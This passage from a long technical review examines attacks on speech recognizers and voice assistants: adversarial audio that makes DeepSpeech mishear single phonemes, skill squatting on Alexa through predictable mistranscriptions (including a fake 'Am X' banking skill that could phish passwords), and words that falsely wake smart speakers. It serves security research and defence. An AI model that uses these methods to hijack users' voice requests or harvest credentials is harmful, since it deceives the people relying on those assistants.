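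The paper reports no listening test either, which is a particular problem for changes this small. The vowels of "can" and "con" are similar enough that the added signal might shift the vowel and make some listeners hear "con" too. Masking models, including the one in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), estimate whether people will notice a noise, not which word they will hear. Schönherr and colleagues asked listeners to transcribe recordings altered to fool Kaldi, another recognizer. The alterations did not make the original words harder to understand, and none of the listeners made out the hidden text. The same test would suit minimal pairs such as "can" and "con".

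### Why the attack works on the whole phrase

Markert and colleagues hoped that changing only one phoneme would reduce the computation. But they point out that the attack also acts on the parts of the phrase that already match the target, because of how the CTC loss is defined.

A toy example shows why. Suppose that a recording of "can" has only three frames, one per letter. The network gives "c" a probability of 0.9 in the first frame and "n" a probability of 0.9 in the last. In the middle frame, it gives "a" 0.7 and "o" 0.2. With three frames and three letters, only one path leads to each word, so the losses are

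loss("can") = −ln(0.9 · 0.7 · 0.9) = 0.57

loss("con") = −ln(0.9 · 0.2 · 0.9) = 1.82

The attack lowers the second number. To see where it pushes, one has to go back a step to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of symbol k, its probability is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all symbols j

The gradient of the loss gives the change in the loss for a small increase in a logit. For the target letter in each frame, it works out as p − 1:

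| Frame | Target letter | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | o | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | n | 0.9 | −0.1 |

A negative gradient means that raising the logit lowers the loss. The gradient is largest in magnitude at the vowel, but the attack also pushes the model to be more certain of the "c" and the "n", although both are already correct.

Once "o" has risen to 0.46 and "a" has dropped to 0.44, the most probable letters spell "con". The loss is then 0.99 and can still fall, so the attack continues to push on all three letters. By the time "o" reaches 0.9, the gradient is −0.1 for each letter, and two thirds of the push now goes to "c" and "n", which were right from the start.

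In a longer phrase, the matching characters can outweigh the changed one even at the beginning. "Yes we can" has ten characters, including the spaces. If the nine matching characters each have a probability of 0.9, their gradients add up to −0.9, compared with −0.8 for the vowel. Real recordings have several frames per letter and many possible paths, which complicates the sum, but the gradient for a matching letter still reaches zero only when the network gives that letter a probability of 1.

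Carlini and Wagner designed another loss to avoid this problem. For each frame, it measures how far the highest-scoring wrong symbol is ahead of the target letter, and it is zero once the target letter leads. In the toy example, with probabilities as the scores, the loss is 0 for "c" and "n" and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for the vowel, so the attack only has to change the vowel. This loss reduced the average noise from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves its amplitude.

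However, the resulting recordings reliably fooled only a decoder that picks the most probable symbol in each frame. With beam search, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it exactly. The public code for version 0.4.1 supports only the CTC loss, which may be why Markert and colleagues used it. The other loss would have suited their phoneme experiment better, since it leaves matching letters alone.

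### The German model was easier to fool with whole phrases

The other four experiments were larger, with 40 attacks per language in each. The table gives the success rates for both stages, the basic attack and the masked version, and the results of Welch's t-test for two measurements from the basic attack.

| Target text | English successes (basic / masked) | German successes (basic / masked) | t for rounds until first success | t for loudness of noise |
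|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different text of similar length | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 5.17 | 3.78 |
| Text 50% longer | 97.5% / 95% | 97.5% / 97.5% | 4.26 | 4.63 |
| Text half as long | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10.25 | 9.35 |
| Original with a negation added | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3.24 | 1.14 |

The t-value is the difference between the English and German averages, divided by the uncertainty of that difference. Positive values mean the German model needed fewer rounds or quieter noise. With 40 attacks per language, a t-value of 10.25 means the averages are about 2.3 standard deviations apart, a very large difference, and 3.24 means they are about 0.7 apart. Every value in the last two columns is statistically significant except 1.14.

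Markert and colleagues also compared the round that produced the best result and the limits within which the noise stayed, bringing the total to 16 comparisons for the basic attack. The German model was easier to fool in 13 of them and the English model in one, while two showed no significant difference. The English result, from the negation experiment, did not hold up in a second test that uses ranks, but the 13 German results did.

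The round in which the attack found its best result is the least informative of the four measurements, because the attack keeps searching for quieter noise after it first succeeds. A late best result may mean only that the attack kept improving. Loudness is easier to interpret, and by that measure the German model was easier to fool in three of the four experiments.

The few failures all came from the experiment with longer targets, and they reflect the length of those targets more than the language. In one failed English attack, the original was "Poor Alice" and the target was "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm". At 39 characters, the target was almost four times as long as the 10-character original, although the experiment was supposed to use targets 50 per cent longer. At 50 frames per second, a one-second recording would leave hardly more than one frame per letter. The German failure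 had a 69-character target of unconnected words for a recording of the 24-character "ich habe lust auf nudeln" (I feel like noodles).

### The masked attack

The difference between the languages mostly disappeared in the second stage, where only 4 of 16 comparisons were significant. Markert and colleagues still conclude that noise is harder to hide in German, mainly because α was often higher and more varied for the German model.

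This reading does not fit how the attack works. Qin and colleagues raise α when a recording still fools the recognizer, so a high α is a sign that the attack can put more emphasis on hiding and still succeed. Markert and colleagues also describe a high α as a sign of a strong attack when they introduce the measurement.

The experiment with shorter targets gives the clearest evidence, as the only one where α differed significantly in both statistical tests. In it, the German recordings had a higher α and a lower masking loss, meaning less of their noise rose above the hearing threshold. Both results suggest that the noise was easier to hide in German, but nobody listened to the recordings, so this conclusion depends entirely on the masking model.

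### Does spelling explain the results?

Markert and colleagues suggest that German spelling's closer match to sound may explain both why the German model was easier to fool with whole phrases and why the English model was easier to fool with single phonemes. Because these results are opposite, they would also need to explain why the effect reverses, and they do not.

One possible explanation is that the network learns very clear links between German sounds and letters, if each sound nearly always goes with the same letters. An attacker would then have a clear sound to imitate for every letter of an entirely new phrase, but changing a single letter would mean overcoming the high probability the network gives the original. In the toy example, lowering the initial probability of "o" from 0.2 to 0.01 raises the loss for "con" from 1.82 to 4.82.

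The negation experiment partly fits this idea, because it kept most of the original phrase and the German model's advantage was smallest there. But the German word "nicht" is longer than the English "not", which could narrow the gap by itself. The German model also had a higher error rate, which makes it doubtful that it was the more certain of the two. The paper does not report the letter probabilities needed to resolve this.

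The number of letters that change could be a simpler explanation. "Can" to "con" changes one letter and "Frau" to "frei" changes two. If each changed letter starts with probability 0.2 and each other letter with 0.9, the loss is 1.82 for "con" and 3.43 for "frei". English also has pairs that change several letters, such as "how" and "high", so the comparison depends on which pairs Markert and colleagues picked. If their German pairs changed more letters on average, the German attacks would have taken more work for that reason alone.

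The German model was also trained on much less speech and less text than the English one, and on a different kind of recording, which makes the two languages harder to compare. Markert and colleagues argue that the German recordings were cleaner, and so assume that German phonemes are hard to replace because of the language and not because of a weakness in the model. But their table of datasets lists Voxforge, about a fifth of the German training speech, as noisy. Training on clean data could also affect how a network responds to added noise, so cleaner recordings would not rule out the model as the cause.

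The significance tests cannot distinguish between these possibilities. With 40 attacks per language, they show that the results are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of phrases. But the study had only one model per language, so another German model might behave differently.

Several experiments could separate the effect of language from other factors. Researchers could train an English model on 162 hours of read speech, with a language model built from 8 million sentences, and see whether the difference remains. They could also train both models to output phonemes instead of letters. If English single-phoneme attacks still took less work, spelling could not be the reason. They could also compare English word pairs that differ by one letter with pairs that differ by several. Markert and colleagues call for a larger phoneme experiment, a study of how accuracy relates to vulnerability, and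 tests on languages less closely related than English and German.

Anyone who repeats the study will have to work with old software. Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* lists the recognizer as discontinued, and its code has been read-only since 19 June 2025. A later version, 0.9.3, reached a word error rate of 7.06 per cent on the clean audiobook test, according to Mozilla's *Releases*. The public attack code needs extensive rewriting to run on version 0.5.1 or later, because Mozilla changed how DeepSpeech calculates acoustic features. A researcher would also have to choose new word pairs, since the paper names only two. A dictionary search could help match the English and German pairs for word frequency and number of changed letters.

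## One-phoneme errors in Amazon Alexa and their use in skill squatting

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa made one-phoneme errors on unaltered recordings, whereas Markert and colleagues had to compute a separate noise for every word they changed. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) measured these errors and found that some recur so regularly that an attacker can predict them. For example, Alexa often transcribed "rip" as "rap" and "luck" as "lock". An attacker can exploit such an error by publishing a voice app whose name matches the wrong word, without altering any audio.

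### How often Alexa got single words wrong

Alexa does not transcribe audio files for the public, so Kumar and colleagues built a small voice app that received Alexa's transcript of each recording and sent it back to them. Their study was black-box because they saw only the transcripts, not the probabilities behind them.

The recordings came from the Nationwide Speech Project, a collection that linguists made to study American accents. Five men and five women from each of six dialect regions each read 188 single words. Kumar and colleagues count 11,460 recordings but do not explain why this exceeds the 11,280 expected from 60 speakers reading 188 words. Alexa sometimes returned different transcripts for the same file, so the team sent each recording 50 times. They collected 572,319 transcripts over 24 hours in January 2018, and another 681 requests got no response.

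Alexa returned the right word 68.9 per cent of the time when tested on single words. It was probably more accurate in people's homes, where neighbouring words could help a language model identify each one. The errors also include "sale" for "sail", although the two sound the same.

Alexa got "forecast", "robin" and "tiger" right every time, but got 9 per cent of the words tested wrong every time. The words with the most errors were mostly one-syllable words, such as "bean", "coal" and "lung". Short words also have the most phonological neighbours, so there are more real words to confuse them with.

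Markert and colleagues made DeepSpeech transcribe "can" as "con". "Con" was one of the words that Alexa never transcribed correctly. Alexa usually transcribed it as "Khan", which has the same phonemes in the CMU dictionary, so it probably recognized the sounds correctly but output the wrong spelling. A noise that made "can" sound like "con" to Alexa might therefore have put "Khan" in the transcript.

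### Errors that repeat

An error is useful to an attacker only if it happens often and in the same way, which many of Alexa's errors did not. Alexa transcribed "unadvised" incorrectly in 147 different ways, including "hundred biased", and the median word had 15 different incorrect transcripts.

Kumar and colleagues therefore identified each word's most common error, the wrong transcript that Alexa returned most often for it. They then calculated two rates:

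error rate = wrong transcripts / all transcripts

share of the most common error = transcripts with that error / wrong transcripts

Alexa transcribed "boil" incorrectly every time, and 94.3 per cent of those errors were "Boyle". Kumar and colleagues called an error systematic if the word's error rate was above 50 per cent and its most common error made up more than 50 per cent of its errors. A word could meet both conditions even if its most common error appeared in only slightly more than a quarter of its transcripts (0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25).

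Of the 188 words, 24 passed. Alexa transcribed eight of them as homophones, which sound the same but are spelled differently, such as "cell" for "sell". It split two compounds ("outdoors" became "out doors", for example) and misspelled "preferably" as "preferrably". Kumar and colleagues listened to the recordings of "mill", "full" and "earthy" but could not tell why Alexa transcribed them as "no", "four" and "Fi".

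In the other ten cases, the transcript differed from the spoken word by one phoneme. The last column of the table shows how often each error sent a request to the wrong app in a later test.

| Spoken word | Most common error | Phoneme change | Type of change | Requests misrouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coal | call | OW to AO | Diphthong to monophthong | 100.0% |
| lung | lang | AH to AE | Monophthong to monophthong | 100.0% |
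| rip | rap | IH to AE | Monophthong to monophthong | 88.8% |
| luck | lock | AH to AA | Monophthong to monophthong | 81.9% |
| dull | doll | AH to AA | Monophthong to monophthong | 80.8% |
| dime | time | D to T | Consonant to consonant | 65.2% |
| wet | what | EH to AH | Monophthong to monophthong | 62.1% |
| sweeten | Sweden | T to D | Consonant to consonant | 57.4% |
| bean | been | IY to IH | Monophthong to monophthong | 17.8% |
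| loud | louder | ER added | Added phoneme | 0.0% |

Seven of the ten errors swap one vowel for another, two swap one consonant for another, and one adds a phoneme. Eight of the nine substitutions are within the same phoneme class, the kind that Markert and colleagues allowed in their experiment. The exception is "coal" to "call", which replaces a diphthong with a monophthong.

Four of the seven vowel errors involve AH, the vowel of "hut". Both consonant errors exchange /t/ and /d/, which differ only in voicing, once in each direction. But ten errors are too few to show which phonemes Alexa confused most. The total also depends on the pronunciations in the dictionary, since many people pronounce "been" exactly like "bean", and for them that error changes only the spelling.

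"Time", "what", "been" and "call" are much more common than the words they replaced, as expected if Alexa favoured likely words. But "lang" is less common than "lung", so word frequency cannot explain every case. Without Alexa's internal scores, Kumar and colleagues could not separate the effect of sound from that of wording.

### How skill squatting works

Companies and individuals outside Amazon make voice apps, called skills, for Alexa. When a user says "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride", Amazon's servers transcribe the request, find the skill called Lyft and pass the request to its developer's server. Until April 2017, users had to enable a skill before using it. Alexa then began opening skills by name alone, so a wrong transcript could open a skill the user had never chosen.

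In skill squatting, an attacker publishes a skill under the name that Alexa tends to transcribe by mistake. Kumar and colleagues compare this to typosquatting, in which someone registers a misspelled web address and waits for people to mistype the real one, though a victim of skill squatting makes no mistake.

To test whether the attack worked on people whose recordings hadn't been used to plan it, the researchers divided the 60 speakers into two halves. They found 27 words with systematic errors in the first half's recordings. For each word, they created one skill with the correct name and another with the wrong one, such as "Boil" and "Boyle". They then sent requests for the correct skill in the voices of the other 30 speakers. They repeated the whole process five times.

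The wrong skill started at least once for 25 of the 27 words, or 92.6 per cent. The paper's introduction gives 91.7 per cent, which matches 22 of the 24 words from the full set of speakers. Because one success was enough, the 25 include "main", which had a success rate of only 3.1 per cent. The average success rate across the 27 words was 59 per cent, and for 18 of them the wrong skill started more than half the time.

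Alexa's error rates in free transcription were a poor guide to how well the attack worked. "Boil" was nearly always transcribed as "Boyle", but no request for the Boil skill reached Boyle, and Kumar and colleagues could not explain why. "Loud" failed because Alexa treated the request as the built-in command "louder" and turned up the volume. Requests for "Coal" and "Sell" went to "Call" and "Cell" every time. Kumar and colleagues suspect that Alexa had fewer options when matching a skill name than when transcribing free speech.

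Alexa transcribed "Con" as "Khan" in 84.2 per cent of requests. Amazon's store had a skill called "Comic Con Dates", which an attacker could have targeted with a skill called "Comic Khan Dates". In total, the 24 words appeared in the names of 31 skills in the store in December 2017, including "Test Your Luck", which an attacker could have imitated with "Test Your Lock".

Misrouting a request does more harm when the skill handles money than when it offers cat trivia. In *Emerging Threats in Internet of Things Voice Services*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) describe a test against the American Express skill, which people open by saying "Amex". When they created a skill called "Am X", Alexa opened it instead of the real one every time. Such a skill could show the user a copy of the American Express login page and collect the password.

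Kumar and colleagues tested the skills in Amazon's developer environment, where the public could not reach them, so their results do not show whether Amazon would have approved the skills or how well the attack would have worked on the public store. They reported the problem to Amazon.

### Errors that depend on the speaker

Alexa systematically misrecognized eleven words only for speakers from a single dialect region and twelve only for speakers of one gender. An attacker could use such words to target one group while leaving most other users unaffected, which Kumar and colleagues call spear skill squatting.

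The attack worked significantly better on the intended group than on speakers overall for 8 of the 11 regional words and 10 of the 12 gender-specific ones. Alexa sent 59.0 per cent of requests for "Fade" from speakers in the Mid-Atlantic region to "Feed", compared with 14.7 per cent overall. It sent 97.9 per cent of women's requests for "Rip" to "Rap", compared with 66.7 per cent overall. In both pairs, the words differ by one phoneme.

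The regional results are less certain than the significance tests suggest. Each region had only ten speakers, so one or two unusual voices could change a result, and repeated requests in the same voice are not independent evidence. The success rates also changed between tests. Requests for "Heal" went to "He'll" 96.4 per cent of the time in the main test but only 34.9 per cent in the regional test.

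### Predicting errors in untested words

An attacker who wants to target a particular skill is unlikely to have recordings of 60 people saying its name. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to predict errors in new words from the phonemes that Alexa had already confused. For example, if Alexa transcribes "luck" as "lock", it may also transcribe "duck" as "dock".

Their method first has to work out which phoneme caused each error:

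1. It lines up the phonemes of the spoken word with those of the transcript so that as many as possible match.
2. If the transcript has an extra phoneme, it assigns it to the spoken phoneme just before.
3. If a single spoken phoneme remains unmatched between two matched ones, or at either end of the word, it records what replaced it.
4. It discards any error that it cannot trace to one phoneme.

For example, when Alexa transcribed "absentee" as "apps and t", the method recorded that B became P and N became N D. When Alexa transcribed "consume" as "film", only the final M matched, so the method discarded the rest.

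The program makes predictions with a dictionary search like the one for "can" and "con", but it chooses which replacements to try based on Alexa's past errors. For example, it predicts "showed" for "should" because Alexa had confused the two vowels. This replaces a monophthong with a diphthong, which a search under the class rule can't do.

Kumar and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings from Forvo, a website where volunteers pronounce words. The method predicted errors for 12,869 words, and Alexa made a predicted error on 3,606 of them, which is 28.0 per cent, although the paper gives 28.8. They sent each recording to Alexa 50 times, so each word had many chances to produce a match. They did not compare the predictions with randomly chosen neighbours, so it is unclear how much using Alexa's past errors improved on an ordinary dictionary search.

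Kumar and colleagues used the same method to estimate that 72.5 per cent of the skill names in Amazon's store were open to squatting. They had no recordings to test this, and the true share is probably lower, since fewer than a third of the words in the Forvo test were misrecognised as predicted.

Kumar and colleagues also found 381 pairs of existing skills whose names Alexa might confuse. One pair was "Phish Geek", about the rock band Phish, and "Fish Geek", about fish. A reviewer of "Phish Geek" complained of hearing that some fish have fangs. The researchers found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen these names to deceive.

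### Voice squatting on Alexa and Google

Zhang, Mi and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and called it voice squatting in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018). One of their examples is a skill named "Capital Won" that takes requests meant for the bank Capital One. They tested Google's assistant as well as Alexa.

Five people each read aloud the names of 100 skills from Amazon's store and 100 from Google's. On average, Alexa got 31 of a speaker's 100 names wrong and Google got 6 wrong. Zhang and colleagues then named new skills after these mistaken transcriptions. More than half of the new skills they tested started every time a speaker asked for the original skill.

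Zhang and colleagues also submitted some skills for publication, which Kumar and colleagues had not done. Amazon approved "smart gap" although a skill called "smart cap" already existed, and Google approved "walk log" alongside "work log". The names in each pair differ by one phoneme, so neither company's review reliably kept out such names. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the two new skills received requests meant for the originals.

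They do have usage data for another trick, which relies on extra words. Alexa matched a request to the longest skill name in it, so a user who said "open sleep sounds please" could start a skill called "sleep sounds please". In three weeks, 325 people used that skill, compared with 200 for one with an unrelated name. Its users also asked more often for things it did not offer, including sounds that only the original skill had. This is good evidence that real users reached the wrong skill, but we can learn little from it about single-phoneme errors.

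To find risky names already in the stores, Zhang and colleagues used a weighted phoneme edit distance, which charges less for some phoneme changes than for others. They took the weights from 9,181 pairs of alternative pronunciations in the CMU dictionary. The cost of replacing phoneme α with phoneme β is

WC(α, β) = 1 − (SF(α, β) + SF(β, α)) / (F(α) + F(β))

where F counts how often a phoneme occurs in these pairs and SF counts how often one replaces the other. If two vowels occur 1,000 times each and replace each other 500 times in all, the cost is 1 − 500/2,000 = 0.75. If they never replace each other, it is 1.

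These weights show which sounds can vary without changing a word, and these may not be the sounds a recognizer confuses. Kumar and colleagues built their model directly from Alexa's errors, but only from its errors on 188 words.

Zhang and colleagues counted two names as confusable if the edit distance between their phonemes was at most 1. This limit is cautious, since the real errors in their tests had distances of 1.8 with computer-generated voices and 3.4 with human ones. It covers names that differ by one replaced phoneme, because a single replacement adds at most 1 to the distance.

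Of 19,670 Alexa skills, 4,718 had a name that could be confused with another skill's. Amazon allowed skills to share a name, and many of these did, including 66 called "cat facts". Excluding identical names leaves 2,630 skills, or 13 per cent of the 19,670.

### Did anyone use the attack?

Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, looked for squatting among 90,194 skills from seven countries' stores. They searched the US store by computer for very similar names, which returned 338 pairs, and discarded those that sounded clearly different, which left 85. They found no systematic malicious use among these, and some developers had registered several spellings of their own skill's name. They add that Amazon may already have removed malicious skills in response to earlier research.

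Their study is weaker evidence about one-phoneme attacks because they removed pairs such as "github stats" and "github status", which differ by one added vowel if the speaker pronounces the first vowel of "status" as in "cat". The 85 remaining pairs were homophones or differed in spelling, punctuation or spacing. The same step could have removed a pair such as "Test Your Luck" and "Test Your Lock".

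Lentzsch and colleagues also used a computer-generated voice to test 36 of the pairs. Alexa tended to select the standard spelling, such as "snake facts" over "snek facts", which makes an attack with an odd spelling less likely to succeed. This tendency does not protect "luck" from "lock", since both are ordinary words.

Lentzsch and colleagues found other gaps in Amazon's review process. They published skills under the names of well-known companies, including Samsung and Microsoft, and changed what a skill did after Amazon had approved it. Such changes are possible because skills run on the developer's own server, so a squatting skill could behave harmlessly until it passed review.

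### Defences

Kumar and colleagues proposed that Amazon compare the phonemes of each new skill name with those of existing ones before approving it. This would catch "smart gap", but it would also block honest developers whose skill names happen to sound similar. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) adds that someone could register a well-known company's name first and demand money for it.

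Hooda and colleagues showed that Amazon's review was still weak by submitting a skill called "Phitbit", which sounds exactly like the fitness service Fitbit. In one round of checks, the reviewers asked for Phitbit, got Fitbit, and reported that the new skill was not working. Amazon approved the skill after a later submission, but they never released it to the public.

Their own defence, SkillFence, is a browser extension that uses other evidence to work out which skill a person wants. If someone regularly visits Fitbit's website or has its Android app, SkillFence enables the Fitbit skill in that person's Alexa account. It then disables skills with similar names, which it finds with the same kind of weighted distance Zhang and colleagues used. It checks that it has the right skill by looking for a link from the company's website to the skill's page in Amazon's store. An attacker can copy a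 skill's description but cannot easily put a link on Fitbit's website.

Hooda and colleagues used a computer-generated voice to test 106 pairs of skills with similar names. With its normal settings, Alexa started the wrong skill 30 times. After they enabled the intended skill and disabled the other, Alexa never started the wrong one, although in 10 cases it started neither. With recordings of human speech, Alexa started the wrong skill in 13 of 48 attempts before the change and in none after it.

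The harder part is knowing which skills to enable. Using data from 116 Alexa owners, Hooda and colleagues report two error rates:

| Measure | Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection | 9.17% | SkillFence disables a skill that the user needs |
| False acceptance | 19.83% | SkillFence fails to disable a possible squatting skill |

They describe the other 90.83 per cent of needed skills as secured, but by their definition this is only the share that SkillFence did not disable. The false acceptance rate also covers any unused skill whose name is close to that of a skill the person uses, and most such skills are probably harmless.

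Both rates depend on links that many companies had not provided. Hooda and colleagues found a suitable link for only 474 of 3,659 skills that connect to a user's account with another service. The 116 participants used 162 different skills. Of these skills, 72 had no link, so the researchers checked them by hand and added them. Without this step, SkillFence would have protected fewer skills. Initial setup took about an hour per user, mainly because the program had to enable and disable skills one by one on Amazon's website.

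### Alexa since 2025

In 2025, Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on large language models. It is designed to infer what users want from an ordinary description, so they need to name a function less often. In an example from Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (2026), a user says that a football shirt needs a deep clean in cold water, and Alexa+ picks the washing machine's cycle.

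Amazon is also changing how outside companies connect their services. iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026) reports that Amazon announced support in July 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. Lyft and Priceline are among the first companies to test it. According to *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (2026), on the German site ifun.de, the tools were available only as a developer preview, and Alexa+ itself was still in early access in Germany.

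These changes could make squatting harder. If a user asks for a ride to the airport, Alexa+ can use the whole request to choose a service, so one wrong phoneme matters less. But a user who asks for a service by name still depends on the recognizer getting that name right. Mistakes could become more expensive, because Amazon is adding voice payments for tickets and bookings.

The error rates that Kumar and colleagues measured in January 2018 may not hold for Alexa+. To find out, researchers would have to send it the same recordings, check whether it still transcribes "luck" as "lock", and test whether such an error still sends a request to the wrong service.

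## Dictionary searches for words that falsely wake smart speakers

A smart speaker should wake only when someone says its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", but similar-sounding words can wake it too. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) call such sounds accidental triggers in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*. In an early example from 2015, Google's assistant mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google".

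Schönherr had earlier led the work on hiding attack noise below the hearing threshold, but accidental triggers need no added noise. To find them, the team first played television programmes and other recordings to smart speakers, then searched a pronouncing dictionary for words that sound like the wake words.

### How a smart speaker decides to wake

A smart speaker analyses every sound around it, but its processor is too weak to transcribe them all, so it runs a small program that checks only for the wake word. On a first-generation Amazon Echo, the model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 MB.

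Schönherr and colleagues gained full access to this Echo's October 2019 software and found that it gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.57 woke the speaker. For scores between 0.1 and 0.57, the software recorded a near miss, but the Echo did not light up or upload any sound. The waking threshold dropped to 0.43 during music and calls, presumably because the speaker's own output makes the wake word harder to detect.

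A higher threshold prevents some false wakes but makes the speaker miss more real requests. In Ruhr University Bochum's *When speech assistants listen even though they shouldn’t*, Dorothea Kolossa, one of the researchers, explains that manufacturers deliberately make the devices forgiving because they would rather have a speaker wake once too often than not at all.

When the Echo wakes, it turns on its light and starts sending sound to Amazon's servers, where a larger model checks for the wake word again. If the larger model does not find it, the server sends the Echo a signal to stop. This takes one or two seconds, but by then the Echo has uploaded at least that much sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the larger model also falsely detects the wake word, the upload can easily last ten seconds or more.

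Amazon introduced this second check in May 2017, and Apple, Google and Microsoft also use one. Xiaomi's speaker seemed to upload near misses too, without turning on its light. Amazon also stores acoustic fingerprints of its commercials so that they do not wake people's speakers, but the Echo had room for only 50 and sometimes matched one to the wrong commercial.

### False wakes in thirteen days of audio

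Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers. Four were Amazon Echo Dots, each set to a different wake word. The other seven ran assistants from Google, Apple, Microsoft, Xiaomi, Tencent, Baidu and Deutsche Telekom. In a soundproof chamber, a loudspeaker about a metre away played 13 recordings of 24 hours each, taken from five television series, four American news programmes and four speech collections. Light sensors registered when a smart speaker lit up.

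The team played each recording twice and replayed every suspected trigger ten times. Two reviewers then removed cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". The table gives the results for the English wake words, with examples from the paper and from the project page by Schönherr and colleagues.

| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
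| Cortana or Hey Cortana | 198 | Montana |
| Alexa | 100 | a lesson, a letter |
| Computer | 80 | commuter, Peter |
| Amazon | 67 | and the zone |
| Echo | 43 | tobacco |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | OK, cool |
| Hey Siri | 9 | a city, Hey Jerry |

The paper's text gives slightly lower totals, such as 99 for "Alexa" and 57 for "Amazon", because it leaves out one of the speech collections, a set of dinner-party recordings. The published collection of triggers contains more than 1,000 verified triggers according to the 2020 preprint, but more than 350 according to the journal version by Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2022), *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers*. The journal's figure is safer to use.

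The four Echo Dots allow the fairest comparison between wake words, because they have the same hardware and software. "Alexa" had more than twice as many accidental triggers as "Echo". The difference between "Cortana" and "Hey Siri" could come from the companies' detectors as much as from the words.

For many wake words, about half the triggers also passed the check in the cloud. Microsoft's check was much stricter and let through only 8 of Cortana's triggers. "A letter" passed both of Alexa's checks, but "we like some privacy" passed only the first.

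Most of the triggers were repeatable. About three quarters of those for the Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of the ten replays. Almost all the triggers were speech, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke the speaker set to "Alexa". Six hours of recorded noise woke none of the speakers.

### The dictionary search

Playing recordings finds only the triggers that happen to be in them. To search more systematically, Schönherr and colleagues measured how far other words are from each wake word in sound:

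1. They used Google's text-to-speech service to produce 50,000 English words in ten American voices, half of them female.
2. They played all the versions to the speakers and recorded 826 triggers.
3. They calculated the phoneme edit distance between each word and the wake word, and adjusted the costs in the formula so that words that had woken a speaker came out as close as possible.
4. With the adjusted distance, they ranked all the single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences in transcripts of the dinner-party conversations.
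5. They synthesized the 100 closest candidates of each length for every wake word and played them to the speakers.

They excluded the wake words themselves and words that sound like parts of them, such as "hay" for "Hey Siri". The distance is

L = (s · S + d · D + i · I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted phonemes, and N is the number of phonemes in the wake word. The scale factors s, d and i set the cost of each kind of change. An unweighted distance sets all three to 1.

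To choose the scale factors, the team tried values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05. They judged each combination by the position of the lowest-ranked word that had woken a speaker. The final values were s = 1.46, d = 1.30 and i = 0.24. Two of these lie outside the range they searched, but 0.90, 0.80 and 0.15 give exactly these numbers when rescaled to average 1. Rescaling does not affect the ranking, which depends only on the ratios between the factors.

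An inserted phoneme adds only about a sixth as much to the distance as a substituted one. This makes sense because a program that detects wake words listens to continuous speech, where other sounds normally come before and after the wake word. "Tobacco" (T AH B AE K OW) ends almost like "Echo" (EH K OW). It has one different vowel and three extra phonemes at the start, so its unweighted distance is (1 + 3)/3 = 1.33. With the scale factors, the distance falls to (1.46 + 3 · 0.24)/3 = 0.73.

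### Weights for individual phonemes

The scale factors are the same for all substitutions, but replacing a vowel with a similar vowel should be penalized less than replacing it with a consonant. The team therefore also gave each phoneme its own weights, obtained from forced alignment, which matches a known sequence of phonemes to a recording and scores the fit.

For example, they took synthetic recordings of "little" and compared the scores for the correct sequence, L IH T AH L, and for L IH T L. The drop in score measures the effect of deleting AH from this word. They repeated this for 100 words containing AH, each in ten voices, and averaged the results to get the weight for deleting AH. They then rescaled the deletion weights so their mean was 1. They calculated the weights for substitutions and insertions in the same way.

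Zhang and colleagues had based their weights for skill names on alternative pronunciations in a dictionary. Forced alignment instead measures how a recognizer responds to actual sound, although the recognizer used was not from the smart speakers.

"Election", one of the triggers for "Alexa", shows how the weights work. "Alexa" has six phonemes, AH L EH K S AH, so N is 6. "Election", IH L EH K SH AH N, differs by two substitutions (IH for AH and SH for S) and one insertion (the final N). "Elect", IH L EH K T, also differs by three changes, but they are two substitutions (IH for AH and T for S) and one deletion (the final AH).

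The scale factors below come from the paper, but the phoneme weights are invented for illustration: 0.4 for replacing AH with IH, 0.5 for replacing S with SH, 1.0 for replacing S with T, 1.0 for inserting N, and 0.7 for deleting AH.

L(election) = (1.46 · 0.4 + 1.46 · 0.5 + 0.24 · 1.0) / 6 = 1.55 / 6 = 0.26

L(elect) = (1.46 · 0.4 + 1.46 · 1.0 + 1.30 · 0.7) / 6 = 2.95 / 6 = 0.49

| Distance from "Alexa" | election | elect |
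|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With scale factors | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| With scale factors and illustrative phoneme weights | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The unweighted distance is the same for both words. The scale factors put "election" ahead because they penalize an added sound less than an omitted one, and the phoneme weights widen the relative gap because S is closer to SH than to T.

### How well the distance predicts false wakes

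Schönherr and colleagues tested the method on each of the nine wake words in turn, using scale factors chosen with the other eight. The last three columns of the table show how many of the 100 closest words had woken the speaker.

| Wake word | Triggers among the 50,000 words | Unweighted | With scale factors | With phoneme weights too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 52 | 9 | 17 | 24 |
| Computer | 75 | 17 | 21 | 32 |
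| Echo | 23 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Amazon | 12 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| OK Google | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
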